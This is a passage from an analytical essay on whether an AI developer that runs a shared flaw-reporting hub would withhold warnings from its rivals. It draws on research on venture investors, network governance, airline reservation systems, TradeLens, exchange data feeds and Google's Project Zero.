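Venture capital firms fund startups, advise them and often sit on their boards. A firm that backs two competing startups becomes a broker between rivals and has a stake in both. In *Exposed*, Pahnke, McDonald and colleagues (2015) studied what happens to those startups.

The researchers tracked all 147 venture-backed American startups founded between 1986 and 2007 that tried to develop devices for minimally invasive surgery. Startups counted as competitors if they worked mainly in the same field, such as cardiology. For each year, the researchers counted how many competitors shared an investor with each startup, and how many of the startup's devices received the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approval required to sell them. In a given year, 53% of the startups shared an investor with at least one competitor.

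A startup with one such competitor introduced 30% fewer products in a year than a startup with none, after allowing for age, funding, patents, field and several other differences. Since the average startup introduced about one product every two years, that is roughly one fewer product every six years. Most of the drop comes from the first such competitor. By the same equation, a second would cut introductions by only about 5% more, and a startup with twenty would introduce about 44% fewer products than a startup with none. The equation uses the logarithm of the number of competitors. When Pahnke and colleagues used the plain number instead, the effect was not statistically significant.

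Their explanation is that shared investors leak information between rivals. Startups tell their investors about product designs and dealings with the regulator, usually without a confidentiality agreement, because venture investors don't like to sign them. A fund makes most of its money from a few big successes, so if it owns part of two rivals, it has a reason to pass information from the one that looks less likely to win to the other. The less favoured startup then gives away its own ideas and hears little about anyone else's. In the terms used for hubs, its reports are misused and information is withheld from it.

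If investors favour some startups over others, the penalty should vary with who the favourite is, and it did.

| Situation of the startup | Change in products introduced when it gains a first shared competitor |
|---|---|
| It was the first of the competitors to get money from a shared investor | −34% |
| The investor is less committed to it than to the competitor | −55% |
| The investor is more committed to it than to the competitor | About 0 |
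| It is farther from the investor than the competitor is | −56% |
| It is nearer to the investor than the competitor is | +21% |
| It has no high-status investor | −22% |
| It has a high-status investor | −43% |
| Its shared investors' average reputation is 25 out of 100 | −35% |
| Their average reputation is 75 out of 100 | −80% |

Commitment here means how many rounds of funding the investor has provided. A hub run by A is the extreme opposite of the case in the third line, because A has put everything into its own product and nothing into B's. On this evidence, B should expect to lose out.

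Pahnke and colleagues found that investors with a good record did more damage than others. They had predicted less damage, because they expected these investors to protect their reputations by not leaking. They suggest that a reputable investor who backs rivals is putting its own interests first and so gives its startups less help. One unexpected result from one industry shouldn't carry too much weight, but it counts against the idea that members are safe with A because A has a good name to lose.

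The researchers inferred that information leaked, without observing it directly, from products that failed to appear, which could have other causes. For example, an investor might back a second startup because the first is already in trouble. To address this, the researchers matched startups that had shared an investor with a competitor to similar ones that hadn't, and compared them before and after. The effect was again negative, but significant only at the 10% level, weaker than the usual 5% standard.

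Patent citations give some support to the leakage explanation. Pairs of competitors cited each other's patents about four times as often after they came to share an investor (0.095 citations on average, up from 0.023). Pairs that didn't compete also cited each other more, but the increase was less than threefold. Citations are a crude guide to what people say in private, as Pahnke and colleagues admit.

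They also interviewed 30 people in and around the industry. All the venture capitalists among them agreed that some firms back competitors but denied that their own firm did. So asking A whether it withholds warnings probably wouldn't help much.

In a later paper on startups that share an investor, Leccese also argues that the investor may steer resources and information to one startup at the other's expense. He gives the example of Alarm.com, which sued its investor ABS Capital Partners for misuse of confidential information after ABS invested in a direct competitor. The lawsuit shows that at least one company took this risk seriously enough to go to court, though it doesn't show that the misuse happened.

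Because every stock trade is recorded, researchers can trace more closely how information spreads through brokers. *The Relevance of Broker Networks for Information Diffusion in the Stock Market*, by Di Maggio, Franzoni and colleagues, found that after an investor with superior information makes a large trade, other institutional investors place unusually many similar trades through the same broker and earn higher returns over the next few days as a result. The paper concludes that well-connected brokers share what they learn selectively, leaking it to their best clients. This is still an inference from the pattern of trades, but it rests on much more detailed data than a yearly count of new products. A hub's operator could share information selectively in the same way by warning its largest customers or partners a week before everyone else.

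### Why brokers lose their position

A broker that exploits its position may not keep it for long. Once the researcher has met B's engineers, she no longer needs A. If A is known to be close to one member, the others will wonder what it tells that member about them. *Stabilizing brokerage* (Golub, Stovel and Meyersson Milgrom, 2011) draws on sociology and economics to explain why brokerage is fragile, and identifies three ways it can become more stable.

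A socially isolated broker, with few other ties to either side, has no friends to favour, so both sides can work with it. A hub would come close to this if its operator sold nothing and did no other business with the members, like the "network administrative organisation" that the governance scholars Keith Provan and Patrick Kenis describe.

Under capture, one side takes over the broker. This can last because everyone knows whose interests the broker serves, but it works poorly for everyone else. A competing operator is captured from the start because it belongs to A. B may still use the hub for news of common threats without reporting its own flaws, and the hub could survive for years in that reduced form.

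The last is organisational grafting, in which a formal organisation builds on existing personal ties. A hub might do this by hiring engineers whom people at several developers already know and trust. Golub and colleagues suggest that grafting may be the most stable solution, but also the one needing the strongest supporting institutions. Those engineers would need some protection against a former or future employer who asked for a favour.

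These mechanisms are reasonable, but researchers haven't tested them much. Zaheer and Kumar (2022) observe in *Network Stability* that researchers have studied when and why brokerage structures last less than they have studied what brokers gain from them.

The systematic review *Bridges, brokers and boundary spanners in collaborative networks* sets out an argument that brokers mostly stay honest because a broker that proves untrustworthy loses the access that made the position valuable. The review describes a study of Chinese and Taiwanese technology firms by Luo, who found that colleagues saw go-betweens as more trustworthy than other people. Luo had also expected go-betweens to raise general trust and cooperation in the company, but the data did not support this.

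Whether this helps B depends on whether A's conduct comes to light. Colleagues in one company work near each other and share managers, so a go-between who garbles messages will probably be found out before long. A hub's members are much less likely to notice when the operator fails to pass something on, so they may keep trusting it when they shouldn't.

### What a broker with a stake can offer

A hub operator that also builds office agents can answer some of these concerns well. A's engineers defend their own agent, so they can tell a serious report from a confused one and know which details B's engineers will need. The William T. Grant Foundation makes a similar case for gatekeepers in its account of how research findings reach practitioners. Because gatekeepers come from the recipient's own setting, they "speak the same language" and can judge what is worth passing along. A neutral body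 without that background might forward everything, leaving B's staff to find one urgent warning among two hundred trivial ones.

A also has its own reasons to spend money on the work. If it needs a laboratory to test its own agent against hidden instructions, testing B's agent there as well costs relatively little. A neutral body would first have to persuade its members to pay for a laboratory. The startups in Pahnke's study also had reasons to accept awkward investors. They needed at least $40 million to bring a product to market, and investors also gave them advice and contacts.

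There is also little evidence that neutral brokers do the job well. THIS Institute's *Understanding knowledge brokerage and its transformative potential* notes that people see independence as an advantage for brokers who link healthcare researchers with clinicians, but that evidence on their effectiveness is limited. An independent hub could be fair and still achieve little.

The reply is strong, but it supports less than an operator might want. A's skill helps with checking a report, which means reproducing the attack and rating its severity. It doesn't explain why A alone should also decide whether and when B hears the result. The same expertise even makes some kinds of withholding easier, since an engineer who knows which detail B needs also knows which one to leave out. The Foundation's gatekeeper also serves colleagues who want the same thing she does, so if she filters badly it is a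 mistake, whereas A might filter badly because it benefits from doing so.

The investor study supports the same conclusion. Sharing an investor with a competitor did not hurt a startup when the investor was more committed to that startup than to the competitor, and startups nearer to the investor even gained. Investors evidently gave something useful to the startups they favoured.

### From managers and investors to AI developers

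None of these brokers is much like A. Burt's managers competed for promotion, but unlike A and B, they had a common employer, which wanted good ideas to spread and could reward people for sharing them. The health policy data concern reputations among organisations that wanted to shape legislation, for whom being heard matters more than receiving a warning on time.

The venture capitalists come closest, because they hold rival startups' secrets and gain more from the success of one than of another. But they own part of both, so they lose their investment if the startup they neglect fails. A loses no such investment when B fails, so its temptation is stronger in this respect. An investor that held shares in several AI developers and also ran a hub for them would match the study much more closely.

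In other respects B is better protected than a startup. Young firms need money badly, so they tell investors a great deal and have little say over whom else the investor backs. They can protect themselves to some extent. Earlier research covered legal protections and careful timing, and Hallen, Katila and Rosenberger's *How Do Social Defenses Work?* adds social defences. A large AI developer has lawyers, can bargain over the hub's terms before it joins, and can refuse to report anything it doesn't want A to know. The 30% figure therefore shouldn't be applied to AI firms, even as a rough guess.

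The structural hole may also be smaller than it looks, because engineers at rival developers sometimes know one another and can share warnings directly. A has little power over a warning that B will soon get from a friend, but far more over reports from strangers and its own staff's findings.

Bargaining power also helps B more against leaks than against A withholding information. B can insist on a contract that restricts what A does with B's reports, and it can choose not to share its most sensitive ones, but neither step obliges A to tell B about the hidden sentence.

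## Three ways to govern a network and which suits rival AI developers

A contract can limit what A does with B's reports, but it leaves A in charge of the hub. The members could instead change who is in charge by running the hub together, choosing one member to run it, or setting up a new body to run it.

Provan and Kenis, in *Modes of Network Governance* (2008), describe these options for any network of three or more independent organisations that pursue a shared goal as well as their own. They argue that the right choice depends on the network's members and their task.

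### The three forms

Under shared governance, the members make decisions together without a separate office. If A, B and C ran a hub this way, their representatives would agree on how quickly to forward reports, and no single firm would speak for the hub.

A lead organisation is a member that also governs the network. It coordinates the main decisions and may pay the running costs itself. For example, a police department might lead a community policing network, and a film studio might lead the companies that make a film. In the running example, A leads the hub.

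A separate administrator exists only to govern the network and doesn't provide the kind of services its members do. It may be one person, or an office with a director, staff and a board that includes network members. It is often a non-profit even when the members are companies.

The best-connected organisation in a network is often in charge, but it doesn't have to be. Provan and Kenis distinguish operational links between members, such as sharing information and referring clients, from governance, which means allocating resources and controlling what the members do jointly.

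Suppose every report passes through A's servers, but a board of members decides what A must forward and how soon. B then needs a way to check that A obeys the board. Now suppose A never sees a report but writes the rule that lets the hub wait 90 days before forwarding a report. B can read that rule but can't change it. Counting A's gatekeeper positions, as Gould and Fernandez do, would detect A's power in the first hub but not in the second.

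### Four conditions

Provan and Kenis predict that each form will work best under a different combination of four conditions.

| Condition | Shared governance | Lead organisation | Separate administrator |
|---|---|---|---|
| How widely trust is spread | Widely, with many members trusting one another | Thinly among members, but concentrated on the leader | Moderately to widely, with members monitoring the administrator |
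| Number of members | Few | Moderate | Moderate to many |
| Agreement on the network's goals | High | Moderately low | Moderately high |
| Need for network-level skills | Low | Moderate | High |

Trust here means being willing to make oneself vulnerable because one expects the other party to behave well. Shared governance doesn't require deep trust, but it does require trust between more than a few pairs of firms. A lead organisation can govern with less trust among the members because each of them deals mainly with the leader. A separate administrator requires more trust among the members than a lead organisation does, because they have to supervise it together.

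Size matters because the number of relationships grows much faster than the number of members. A network of n members has n(n − 1)/2 pairs, so 6 members make 15 pairs and 20 make 190. Provan and Kenis suggest that shared governance works best with fewer than six to eight organisations, although they don't regard any number as exactly right.

Members who agree on goals can govern themselves. When they agree on less, a leader can settle questions they can't, though Provan and Kenis doubt such a network will last. If they agree on almost nothing, there may be little point in having a network.

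Network-level skills are those the group needs as a whole, such as resolving disputes, monitoring quality, raising money and dealing with governments. The group needs them more when its members' work is closely connected or outsiders make heavy demands.

According to the theory, a form of governance is less likely to succeed the more conditions it fails to match and the worse the mismatches are. The theory doesn't rank the conditions by importance, which becomes a problem when they favour different forms.

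### Three tensions

Even a well-chosen form has weaknesses. Shared governance builds commitment by consulting every member, but this is slow, and members may tire of meetings until a few of them do most of the work. A lead organisation is quicker, but leaves the other members somewhat less committed. A separate administrator balances inclusion and efficiency more evenly, though it still favours efficiency. A hub can't meet every time an attack is under way, but its members could agree in advance on rules for urgent warnings.

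A network also needs legitimacy with its own members, who must believe that cooperation is worthwhile, and with outsiders such as funders and governments. Shared governance is better at convincing members, while a lead organisation is better at convincing outsiders because it can lend the network its own reputation. A separate administrator tends to attend to one group and then the other.

*Towards an exogenous theory of public network performance* (Kenis and Provan, 2009) describes Human and Provan's comparison of two networks of small firms. The network that first gained its members' support survived a major crisis. The other sought outside recognition first, never overcame its internal problems and failed. Two cases can't prove much, but they are a useful warning for an AI hub. A famous developer's name might impress legislators long before rival developers see any reason to send the hub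 a report.

The last tension is between flexibility and stability. Shared governance adapts easily as members come and go, while the other two forms are more stable. A hub needs flexibility because attackers change their methods, and stability so that B's engineers know where to send a report at any hour. Stability can also suit a leader merely because it keeps the leader in its position.

### When the leader has its own agenda

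Kenis and Provan warn that a lead organisation "may have its own agenda" and can easily dominate the other members, who then become resentful and resist. Because the leader does most of the governing, the other members may also lose interest in the common goals and pursue their own. Provan and Kenis add that the leader may lack the skills the network needs and may not want to pay to acquire them.

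A guide for managers from the IBM Center for The Business of Government distinguishes managing a network from working in one. The manager of a network should act as a "good faith" broker and decide according to the network's goals, not the interests of individual members. A manager who represents a member owes primary loyalty to that member. The head of A's hub team has both jobs, and they conflict when the researcher's report about B's agent arrives.

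The theory mainly predicts that members will lose commitment, the last of the four harms described at the start. It predicts less about withholding.

Members who accept A as a temporary leader may also find it hard to replace A. Provan and Kenis expect networks to move from shared governance towards a leader or a separate administrator, and from a leader towards a separate administrator, but seldom back to shared governance. Moving from a leader to a separate administrator requires a deliberate decision, and A would have a say in it.

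*Modes of network governance revisited* (Van den Oord, Kenis and colleagues, 2023) describes a European network of human rights institutions that began with shared governance, acquired a leader and later set up a separate administrator, much as the theory predicts. Another network, while repairing trust, moved partly in the other direction, from a lead organisation to a mixture of leadership and shared governance. Members may therefore be able to take back some control, but they probably shouldn't count on it.

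### Six frontier developers

Suppose six developers of competing models, like those in the Frontier Model Forum, want to share safety information. They form only 15 pairs and can all meet in one room. Their small number favours shared governance, although six is close to the suggested limit for it.

Trust is more difficult because the firms compete for the same customers, even though some engineers know and trust people at rival firms. That looks like the scattered trust between pairs that Provan and Kenis consider too little for shared governance. A lead organisation would need the confidence of the other five, and it's hard to think of a developer that would have it. A separate administrator fits better, provided the six trust one another enough to supervise it.

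How much they agree on goals depends on the kind of report they share. All six want to stop an attacker whose method works on everyone, so they agree strongly about common threats, and shared governance fits. They probably agree much less about flaws specific to one rival. B wants to hear about its flaw early and keep it quiet, while C may want to know at once because it built a product on B's model. Agreement on these reports may be moderately low, which in the theory favours a lead organisation.

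The skills a network needs also depend on the task. Each developer has its own security staff, so exchanging attackers' methods may require little more than a secure channel and some legal advice. Checking a flaw in B's agent without relying on B's competitors requires independent testers and someone to settle disputes, which favours a separate administrator.

Shared governance is therefore a reasonable choice for handling common threats, though the main doubt is whether rival developers trust each other enough. For flaws specific to one developer, the network's size favours shared governance, the level of trust and the skills needed favour a separate administrator, and the level of agreement on goals favours a lead organisation.

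The last of these deserves the least weight. A leader is useful when members disagree because it can decide for them, but a competing operator is a party to the disagreement. If A decides whether C hears about B's flaw, it chooses between two rivals and may gain from either answer. Provan and Kenis recognise part of the problem, noting that members with similar purposes may find it harder to work together when competition makes them reluctant to share information.

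### More than a hundred developers, vendors and users

Now suppose the network has 120 members, including AI developers, companies that sell security tools and businesses that use office agents. SAFE could resemble this if it attracted many members beyond the firms that drafted it. With 7,140 pairs of members, the network cannot share governance of every decision. A separate administrator suits a network of this size better, though a leader could also handle more members than a committee of equals.

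Most of the 120 businesses have never dealt with one another, so they have little trust in each other. In that case the theory favours a lead organisation, if trust is concentrated on it. That could happen with a large developer whose products most of the businesses already use. A hospital that runs A's agent might be content to let A manage its reports because the two don't compete, but B would feel differently because it is A's rival.

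The leader's customers would therefore trust it, but its competitors would not. A might serve a hundred businesses well and the few rival developers badly. The businesses would still suffer, because many of them use the rivals' agents and depend on the rivals to fix those agents' flaws.

Participants are also likely to agree only partly on goals. Developers want time to fix problems, users want to know immediately whether to switch something off, and security vendors may want details that help them improve their tools. Such partial agreement favours a lead organisation, but the earlier objection still applies when the leader competes with some of the members.

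Running a hub takes a lot of skill, which favours a separate administrator. Somebody has to check reports about many products, work out who is affected, respond to governments and make sure a report from a small business gets attention.

So size and skills favour a separate administrator, while thin trust and limited agreement favour a leader. *Networks Briefing*, from Britain's health research institute, NIHR, advises considering a neutral manager or agency where interests compete. It also recommends avoiding large networks, because they cost a lot to administer and become slow. Members could reduce disagreement by giving the hub a narrower task, such as forwarding reports of urgent flaws to affected members within a fixed time. A separate administrator would then have clearer instructions.

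Developers could also combine these forms of governance. Van den Oord and colleagues cite a study of the Universal Postal Union, where a congress of members sets policy and a separate administrator carries it out. In a hub with 120 members, all of them could vote once a year on the forwarding rules without having to discuss individual reports.

### Testing the theory

The best-known early study came before the theory and compared mental health care in four American cities. *A Preliminary Theory of Interorganizational Network Effectiveness* (Provan and Milward, 1995) used surveys, interviews, documents and observation to learn how organisations in each city worked together. It judged each network by outcomes for a sample of clients, as reported by the clients, their families and their case managers.

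In the study, more centralised networks did better, and stability helped explain good results even where money was short. But centralisation describes how organisations are connected, so this doesn't show that a lead organisation should have authority over every decision. The study also compared only four networks, on several characteristics at once.

Kenis and Provan point out that the four networks' effectiveness also depended on whether clients, families or case managers judged it. An AI hub may face the same problem. A could report that it forwarded 98% of warnings within a week while B complained that the two warnings it needed most came too late, and both could be right.

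A larger Dutch study included the form of governance. Raab, Mannak and Cambré's *Combining structure, governance, and context* (2015) examined 39 crime prevention networks called Safety Houses. The researchers used documents, interviews, observation and a participant survey for ten of them, and interviewed the network managers for the other 29.

They then applied crisp-set qualitative comparative analysis, which records whether each network has each characteristic and looks for combinations associated with success. Effective Safety Houses were at least three years old, very stable and centrally integrated, and they had either considerable resources or a separate administrator. *Zijn veiligheidshuizen effectief?* (Mannak, Moors and Raab, 2012) describes this administrator as a neutral coordinator.

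A separate administrator could thus make up for a lack of money, and well-funded networks could succeed without one. This may not hold for frontier developers, even though they can afford a generous budget, because the finding comes from the Safety Houses, whose goal was to prevent crime. More money would pay for more testers at A's hub without giving A a reason to tell B what they find.

The three-year minimum may also be a reason for some patience with new AI hubs. Kenis and Provan similarly cite evidence that health and social service networks may need three to five years to improve outcomes for people with serious illness. But waiting can harm B's customers, who can lose many files in three years.

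Other studies complicate the case for centralisation. *Exploring the Determinants of Network Effectiveness* used regression and a version of the Dutch method that allows for degrees, and found several routes to success among 22 neighbourhood networks in Beijing. *What Determines the Effectiveness of Neighborhood Governance Networks?*, a conference paper using the same two methods, found no evidence that centralisation improved effectiveness.

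*Network Effectiveness in Context* found three combinations of characteristics associated with better student achievement in education networks. Two included decentralised governance, and one of those involved larger networks with less money. That combination counts against Provan and Kenis's expectation that large networks need central governance. But schools may be able to improve their own teaching without much coordination, whereas B can't repair a flaw until someone tells it the flaw exists.

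Van den Oord and colleagues looked for direct tests of the theory. They started with 1,357 articles that cited Provan and Kenis and reviewed 184 empirical ones. Only six of these considered all four conditions, and another six considered three.

The results were mixed. One study partly supported the prediction about trust under shared governance. For lead organisations, one study partly supported the predictions about trust and size, and another partly contradicted those about trust and agreement on goals. The latter study's explanation was that organisations in a developing country depended on one another for resources. Similarly, a small AI developer could stay in a hub it distrusted because it rented computing power from the lead organisation.

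The prediction about separate administrators did somewhat better. Two studies supported it explicitly, one did so implicitly and one had mixed results. Van den Oord and colleagues still conclude that all eight of Provan and Kenis's propositions, including those about tensions and change over time, have yet to be verified. The theory is therefore most useful as a list of things to check, and it can't show that a separate administrator would succeed in AI.

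### From public services to commercial rivals

Most of this evidence comes from public services. Among the reviewed studies that covered a single sector, about 60% concerned health, social work, public administration, defence or social security, and only 7% concerned manufacturing. Developer A might gain customers if a rival failed to hear about a danger. Public agencies also compete for budgets and credit, but a mental health clinic doesn't normally gain customers this way.

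Human and Provan's comparison is closer to the case of rival AI developers, because it covers networks of wood-processing firms, and some members of such networks may be actual or potential competitors. A non-profit administrator guided each of the two networks, and one network still failed. Replacing a competing operator would end A's conflict of interest, but the new administrator would still have to convince developers that its warnings were worth the risk of reporting.

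Research on innovation networks deals more directly with networks led by a company. In *Orchestrating Innovation Networks* (2006), Charles Dhanaraj and Arvind Parkhe argue that a leading firm has to help knowledge move between members, ensure members get a fair share of the value they create, and keep the network stable. They suggest using fair procedures and joint ownership to reassure members about their share. Their article is theoretical, but it helps explain why companies sometimes accept a powerful leader with its own commercial interests.

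Such a leader usually needs the other firms to do well. A studio can't release its film if the visual effects company doesn't finish its work, and a manufacturer can't sell a car without brakes from its supplier. If either withholds information its partner needs, its own product suffers. Among rival AI developers, A needs B's reports and may need B to protect the industry's reputation, but A's own office agent works just as well when B's is leaking files.

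## Hubs run by competitors in airlines, shipping, stock trading and software security

For about two decades, American Airlines and United each owned a computer system that travel agents used to find and book flights, including competitors' flights. Hiding those competitors' flights from travellers would not have affected how well either airline's own planes flew. Shipping companies, stock exchanges and Google have since been in similar positions.

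### Sabre and Apollo

American's system was Sabre and United's was Apollo. American first used Sabre for its own bookings and opened it to outside travel agents in 1976, according to *Sabre (travel reservation system)*. The airlines had discussed building a shared system, but American and United, which had the most advanced technology, walked out of the industry committee to develop their own. GAO, the auditing office of the US Congress, put Sabre's share of the reservation-system market at 42% in 1986, when American had 14.5% of the airline market. So American decided how a large number of travellers saw other airlines' flights.

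The owners gained from display bias, which means listing the owner's flights first on the screen. Suppose a traveller wants to fly from Chicago to Dallas at nine, and a rival has a flight then but American's leaves at eleven. A neutral display would start with the rival's flight, but a biased one starts with American's and may push the rival's onto the second screen. All the flights are still listed, with correct details. But agents were more likely to book flights near the top, and the US Department of Transportation explained in the Federal Register (1997) that an owner could win bookings this way even when a rival's flight suited the passenger better. Developer A could do much the same with flaw reports by forwarding all of them but marking B's as low priority.

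GAO's *Airline Competition* (1986) describes how airline-owned reservation systems listed their owners' flights first until 1984. American's president, Robert Crandall, told Congress in 1983 that preferential display was the competitive reason for creating its system, Sabre. Sabre also reportedly suppressed Continental's discount fares on 49 routes where the two airlines competed, though this is less well documented. If true, this did more harm than a low position on the screen, because travel agents could scroll down to find a flight but could not see a suppressed fare.

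It's hard to say how many bookings the owners diverted. The Los Angeles Times (1986) quoted an estimate that American's competitors would lose $120 million a year if each of roughly 50,000 Sabre terminals diverted one trip a month, which works out to $200 a trip. The estimate shows how much money a small bias could move, but the monthly trip was assumed, not observed. The same article says Sabre had 44,300 terminals, which would lower the estimate to about $106 million.

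Rival airlines complained, but they could hardly leave. The Department of Transportation later explained that the systems did not have to compete for airlines because each travel agency relied mainly on one system. An airline that pulled out of Sabre would have disappeared from the screens of 10,600 travel agents. As late as 1996, the Justice Department held that an airline had to take part in every system or give up the agents who used it. US Airways quoted this view when it sued Sabre years later. United and American told GAO that their profits were a fair return on innovation and in line with those from similarly risky investments.

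British Airways had more bargaining power, at least in Britain. It complained that Sabre favoured American's routes even when British Airways' routes were more convenient, and it allowed British travellers to book its flights only through its own system, Travicom. The two airlines eventually settled. Sabre got the right to sell British Airways tickets, and American adjusted Sabre to remove any bias.

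The US Civil Aeronautics Board, which then regulated airlines, banned biased flight displays in reservation systems from November 1984. The ban did not stop the airlines that owned the systems from earning substantial extra revenue. According to GAO, the Department of Transportation attributed this to a "halo effect": travel agencies that had a good working relationship with American over Sabre, its reservation system, tended to book American flights too.

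Some bias also moved to places where it was harder to see. Sabre and Apollo hosted their owners' internal reservation systems, and GAO found that this could make looking up and booking the owner's flights easier and more reliable than doing the same for another airline's. The owners, American and United, thought the differences had little effect on bookings but said they were eliminating them. An AI hub could have the same problem if A's engineers received flaw reports directly in their bug-tracking software, while B's engineers had to download a file and work out what it meant.

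The rules seem to have worked better over time. In 2003 the Department of Justice concluded that the bans on biased displays and unequal functions appeared to have achieved their goals. It had a much lower opinion of rules meant to reduce the systems' market power, such as those on mandatory participation and contracts with travel agents. Regulators could evidently stop operators from treating their rivals worse but couldn't reduce the rivals' dependence on them.

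The conflict ended when the airlines gave up their reservation systems. Sabre became independent of American in March 2000, and by January 2004 no US carrier owned or operated such a system, as Route Fifty's *Transportation to lift rules on airline reservation systems* (2004) reported. By then, travellers could also buy tickets online. The government let most of the rules lapse that month and kept the ban on display bias for a six-month transition, according to the Federal Register. Travel management companies quoted in Business Travel News' *GDSs Rework Pricing As DOT Discards Regulations* (2004) still warned business customers to watch for display bias. An independent operator has no flights of its own to favour, but it could favour the airlines that offer it the best terms.

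### TradeLens

TradeLens was a platform for sharing shipping documents and tracking cargo. IBM and GTD Solution, a division of the Danish shipping company Maersk, launched it in August 2018, according to FreightWaves' *TradeLens global data-sharing platform shuttering*. It connected shippers, shipping lines, ports and customs authorities through a blockchain, a shared record that one participant cannot easily alter unnoticed.

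Maersk could earn money from the platform, and it might learn who was shipping what with its competitors. A blockchain makes a record hard to tamper with, but it doesn't settle who may read the record, who sets the fees or who decides what to build next. A rival line had good reason to ask about all three before connecting its systems.

The public explanations for what went wrong with TradeLens concern participation and money. They include no claim that Maersk misused anyone's data or withheld anything from its rivals. TradeLens is therefore a test of the fourth harm in the hypothetical hub, where members hold back because of what the operator might do.

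Rivals did hesitate. Rolf Habben Jansen, head of the German line Hapag-Lloyd, said in 2018 that the platform would need governance that made it belong to the industry and not just to Maersk and IBM. The founders presented TradeLens as open and neutral, and Maersk took part through its GTD division. This formally separated the platform from the shipping line, but Maersk still owned the division and would have benefited if rivals lost customers.

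The reassurance partly worked. Five of the six largest carriers had signed up by the middle of 2019, according to ABI Research. But Hapag-Lloyd and the Japanese line Ocean Network Express only finished connecting their systems in June 2021, almost three years after the launch (IBM, 2021). In November 2022 the founders announced they were closing the platform.

Maersk (2022) said that TradeLens had not become commercially viable because "the need for full global industry collaboration has not been achieved." This explanation was convenient for Maersk, which could praise its own technology and blame others for not using it enough, so it does not prove that rivals will never trust a platform run by a competitor.

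Most of the biggest rivals joined TradeLens, so rivalry can't fully explain its failure. ABI Research points to fragmented supply chains. One container may involve a factory, a trucking company, two ports, a bank and several public authorities, and a digital record saves little work if half of them still want paper. A platform with no shipping company behind it would have had the same problem. TradeLens also had to make a profit as an independent business, whereas a safety hub could survive on membership fees and grants if its members thought it useful.

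Rivalry may still have contributed to TradeLens's closure by delaying other big shipping lines from connecting. Customers had less reason to pay for TradeLens before those lines were connected, and Hapag-Lloyd and Ocean Network Express were fully connected for only about 17 months before the closure announcement. But the delay could equally have come from the technical work of linking old computer systems. The available evidence doesn't show how much each cause mattered.

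The case is evidence against judging an AI hub by its list of members. B could join A's hub, let A announce it, and then spend two years discussing data formats without sending any reports.

### The stock exchanges' price feed

In the United States the same share trades on many exchanges, so investors need to know which one has the best price. Perkins Coie explains that a public data feed collects quotes and trades from every trading venue and publishes the highest price any buyer will pay for a share and the lowest any seller will accept. The feed also announces when trading in a share must stop.

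The exchanges run this feed together, an example of shared governance. They set up this arrangement in the 1970s, when a share traded mostly on the exchange that listed it and the exchanges had different ownership structures. Today exchanges also sell private feeds, which deliver prices faster and in more detail. Traders have more reason to buy a private feed when the public one is worse.

Two members of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US markets regulator, voted against asking the exchanges to fix this themselves. Markets Media's *SEC Inches Market Data Reform Forward* quotes one of them, who objected that the exchanges "profit by controlling the public feed while selling superior private data". The exchanges only had to be slow to improve a public feed that they all had a reason to leave as it was; they didn't have to hide a price or break a promise. Whether that counts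 as withholding depends on how good the public feed was supposed to be, which the exchanges mostly decided.

This also exposes a weakness in the case for shared governance. In the hypothetical hub, B and C can stop A from favouring itself because their interests differ from A's. The exchanges compete, but they all had an interest in selling private data, so giving each of them a vote did not help the customers. AI developers that ran a hub together might closely watch how each one handles reports of the others' flaws and still agree to tell their customers very little.

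Brokers and fund managers who disliked the public feed had no good alternative, because buying a private feed meant paying the same exchanges more. So they complained to the SEC.

In May 2020 the SEC (2020) ordered the exchanges and FINRA, an industry body that supervises brokers, to propose a new plan for governing the feed. The SEC's chairman at the time, Clayton (2020), said the order was meant to ensure that conflicts of interest were "appropriately managed", partly through broader representation on the committee in charge. The main changes were these:

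- Exchanges with the same owner would vote as a group. The SEC had proposed to cap each group at two votes, according to Markets Media.
- People from outside the exchanges and FINRA, such as an institutional investor, would hold a third of the votes.
- The administrator of the feed would have to be independent of any exchange that sells market data.

The SEC also approved amendments that required disclosure of conflicts of interest under the existing arrangements and addressed confidentiality, according to Mondaq's *SEC Directs Equity Exchanges and FINRA to Submit New Consolidated NMS Plan*.

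Nasdaq, NYSE and Cboe ran 12 of the 16 exchanges, according to *U.S. exchanges win court appeal on SEC market data order*. In a rough count that gives each exchange one vote and leaves out FINRA, the three companies have 75% of the votes. Capping each company at two votes leaves them with 6 of 10, which is still a majority. Also giving outsiders a third of the votes raises the total to 15 and reduces the three companies' share to 40%.

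The exchanges sued, and in July 2022 a federal appeals court, the D.C. Circuit (2022), struck down the votes for outsiders but rejected the challenges to group voting and to the independent administrator. It cancelled the SEC's approval of the whole plan because it found that the part about outsiders could not be separated from the rest. The SEC's original order to propose a plan largely survived, according to the summary of the opinion reproduced by Singer. Two months earlier, the same court had upheld a separate set of SEC rules on how firms collect and distribute the data.

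The ruling removed the one change that would have ended the three companies' majority in the rough count above. It concerned the SEC's authority under securities law, so it doesn't mean that outside votes are a bad idea. An AI hub could give customers or independent researchers votes in its founding agreement, without having to impose them on anyone.

More than three years after its first order, the SEC (2023) again ordered the exchanges and FINRA to submit a plan for redesigning their own supervision, and left the old arrangements in force until a new plan took effect. The SEC had far more power over the exchanges than any AI hub member would have over A.

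### Google's Project Zero

Google set up Project Zero in 2014 to find security flaws before attackers do. Google sells phones and makes a browser and an operating system. The team looks for flaws in Google's products as well as in those of Apple, Microsoft, Samsung and others. It reports what it finds to the company concerned and publishes the technical details by a fixed date.

Project Zero finds flaws itself instead of collecting reports from members, so it isn't a full hub. In CERT/CC's terms, the team is finder and reporter, and Google is a vendor. The case therefore shows how a competitor behaves once it knows about a rival's flaw, but not whether rivals would trust Google with their secrets.

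Google, like A, could gain from keeping quiet about such a flaw. It could also gain from publishing details before Apple has a fix, which would make Apple look careless and put its users in danger. Once the team has filed a report, a deadline removes most of the temptation to keep quiet, but it makes publishing too early more of a concern.

According to Google Project Zero (2019), an FAQ last updated in July 2025, the researchers let vendors decide when to publish security flaws for more than a decade. Many fixes took over six months and some never came. The team then set a 90-day limit. By July 2025 it had 2,131 reports under this rule and had published 95 of them without a fix, so vendors had fixed 95.5% in time. From February 2015, vendors could get up to 14 extra days if a fix was almost ready. Of the 1,927 reports since then, vendors fixed 1,629 within 90 days and 238 in the extra time,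 and the other 60 became public unfixed.

These figures include reports that were still open, but they suggest that most vendors can work to a deadline. They don't prove that the deadline made vendors faster, since the whole industry was getting better at security. Schoen (2022), who worked on the team, adds that vendors may treat its reports as a special case because of the threat of publication. A firm that responds quickly to Google could therefore be slower to respond to others.

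Schoen also compared vendors on flaws that the team reported from 2019 to 2021 and that had since been fixed.

| Vendor | Flaws fixed | Fixed within 90 days | Average days to fix |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apple | 84 | 73 | 69 |
| Microsoft | 80 | 61 | 83 |
| Google | 56 | 53 | 44 |
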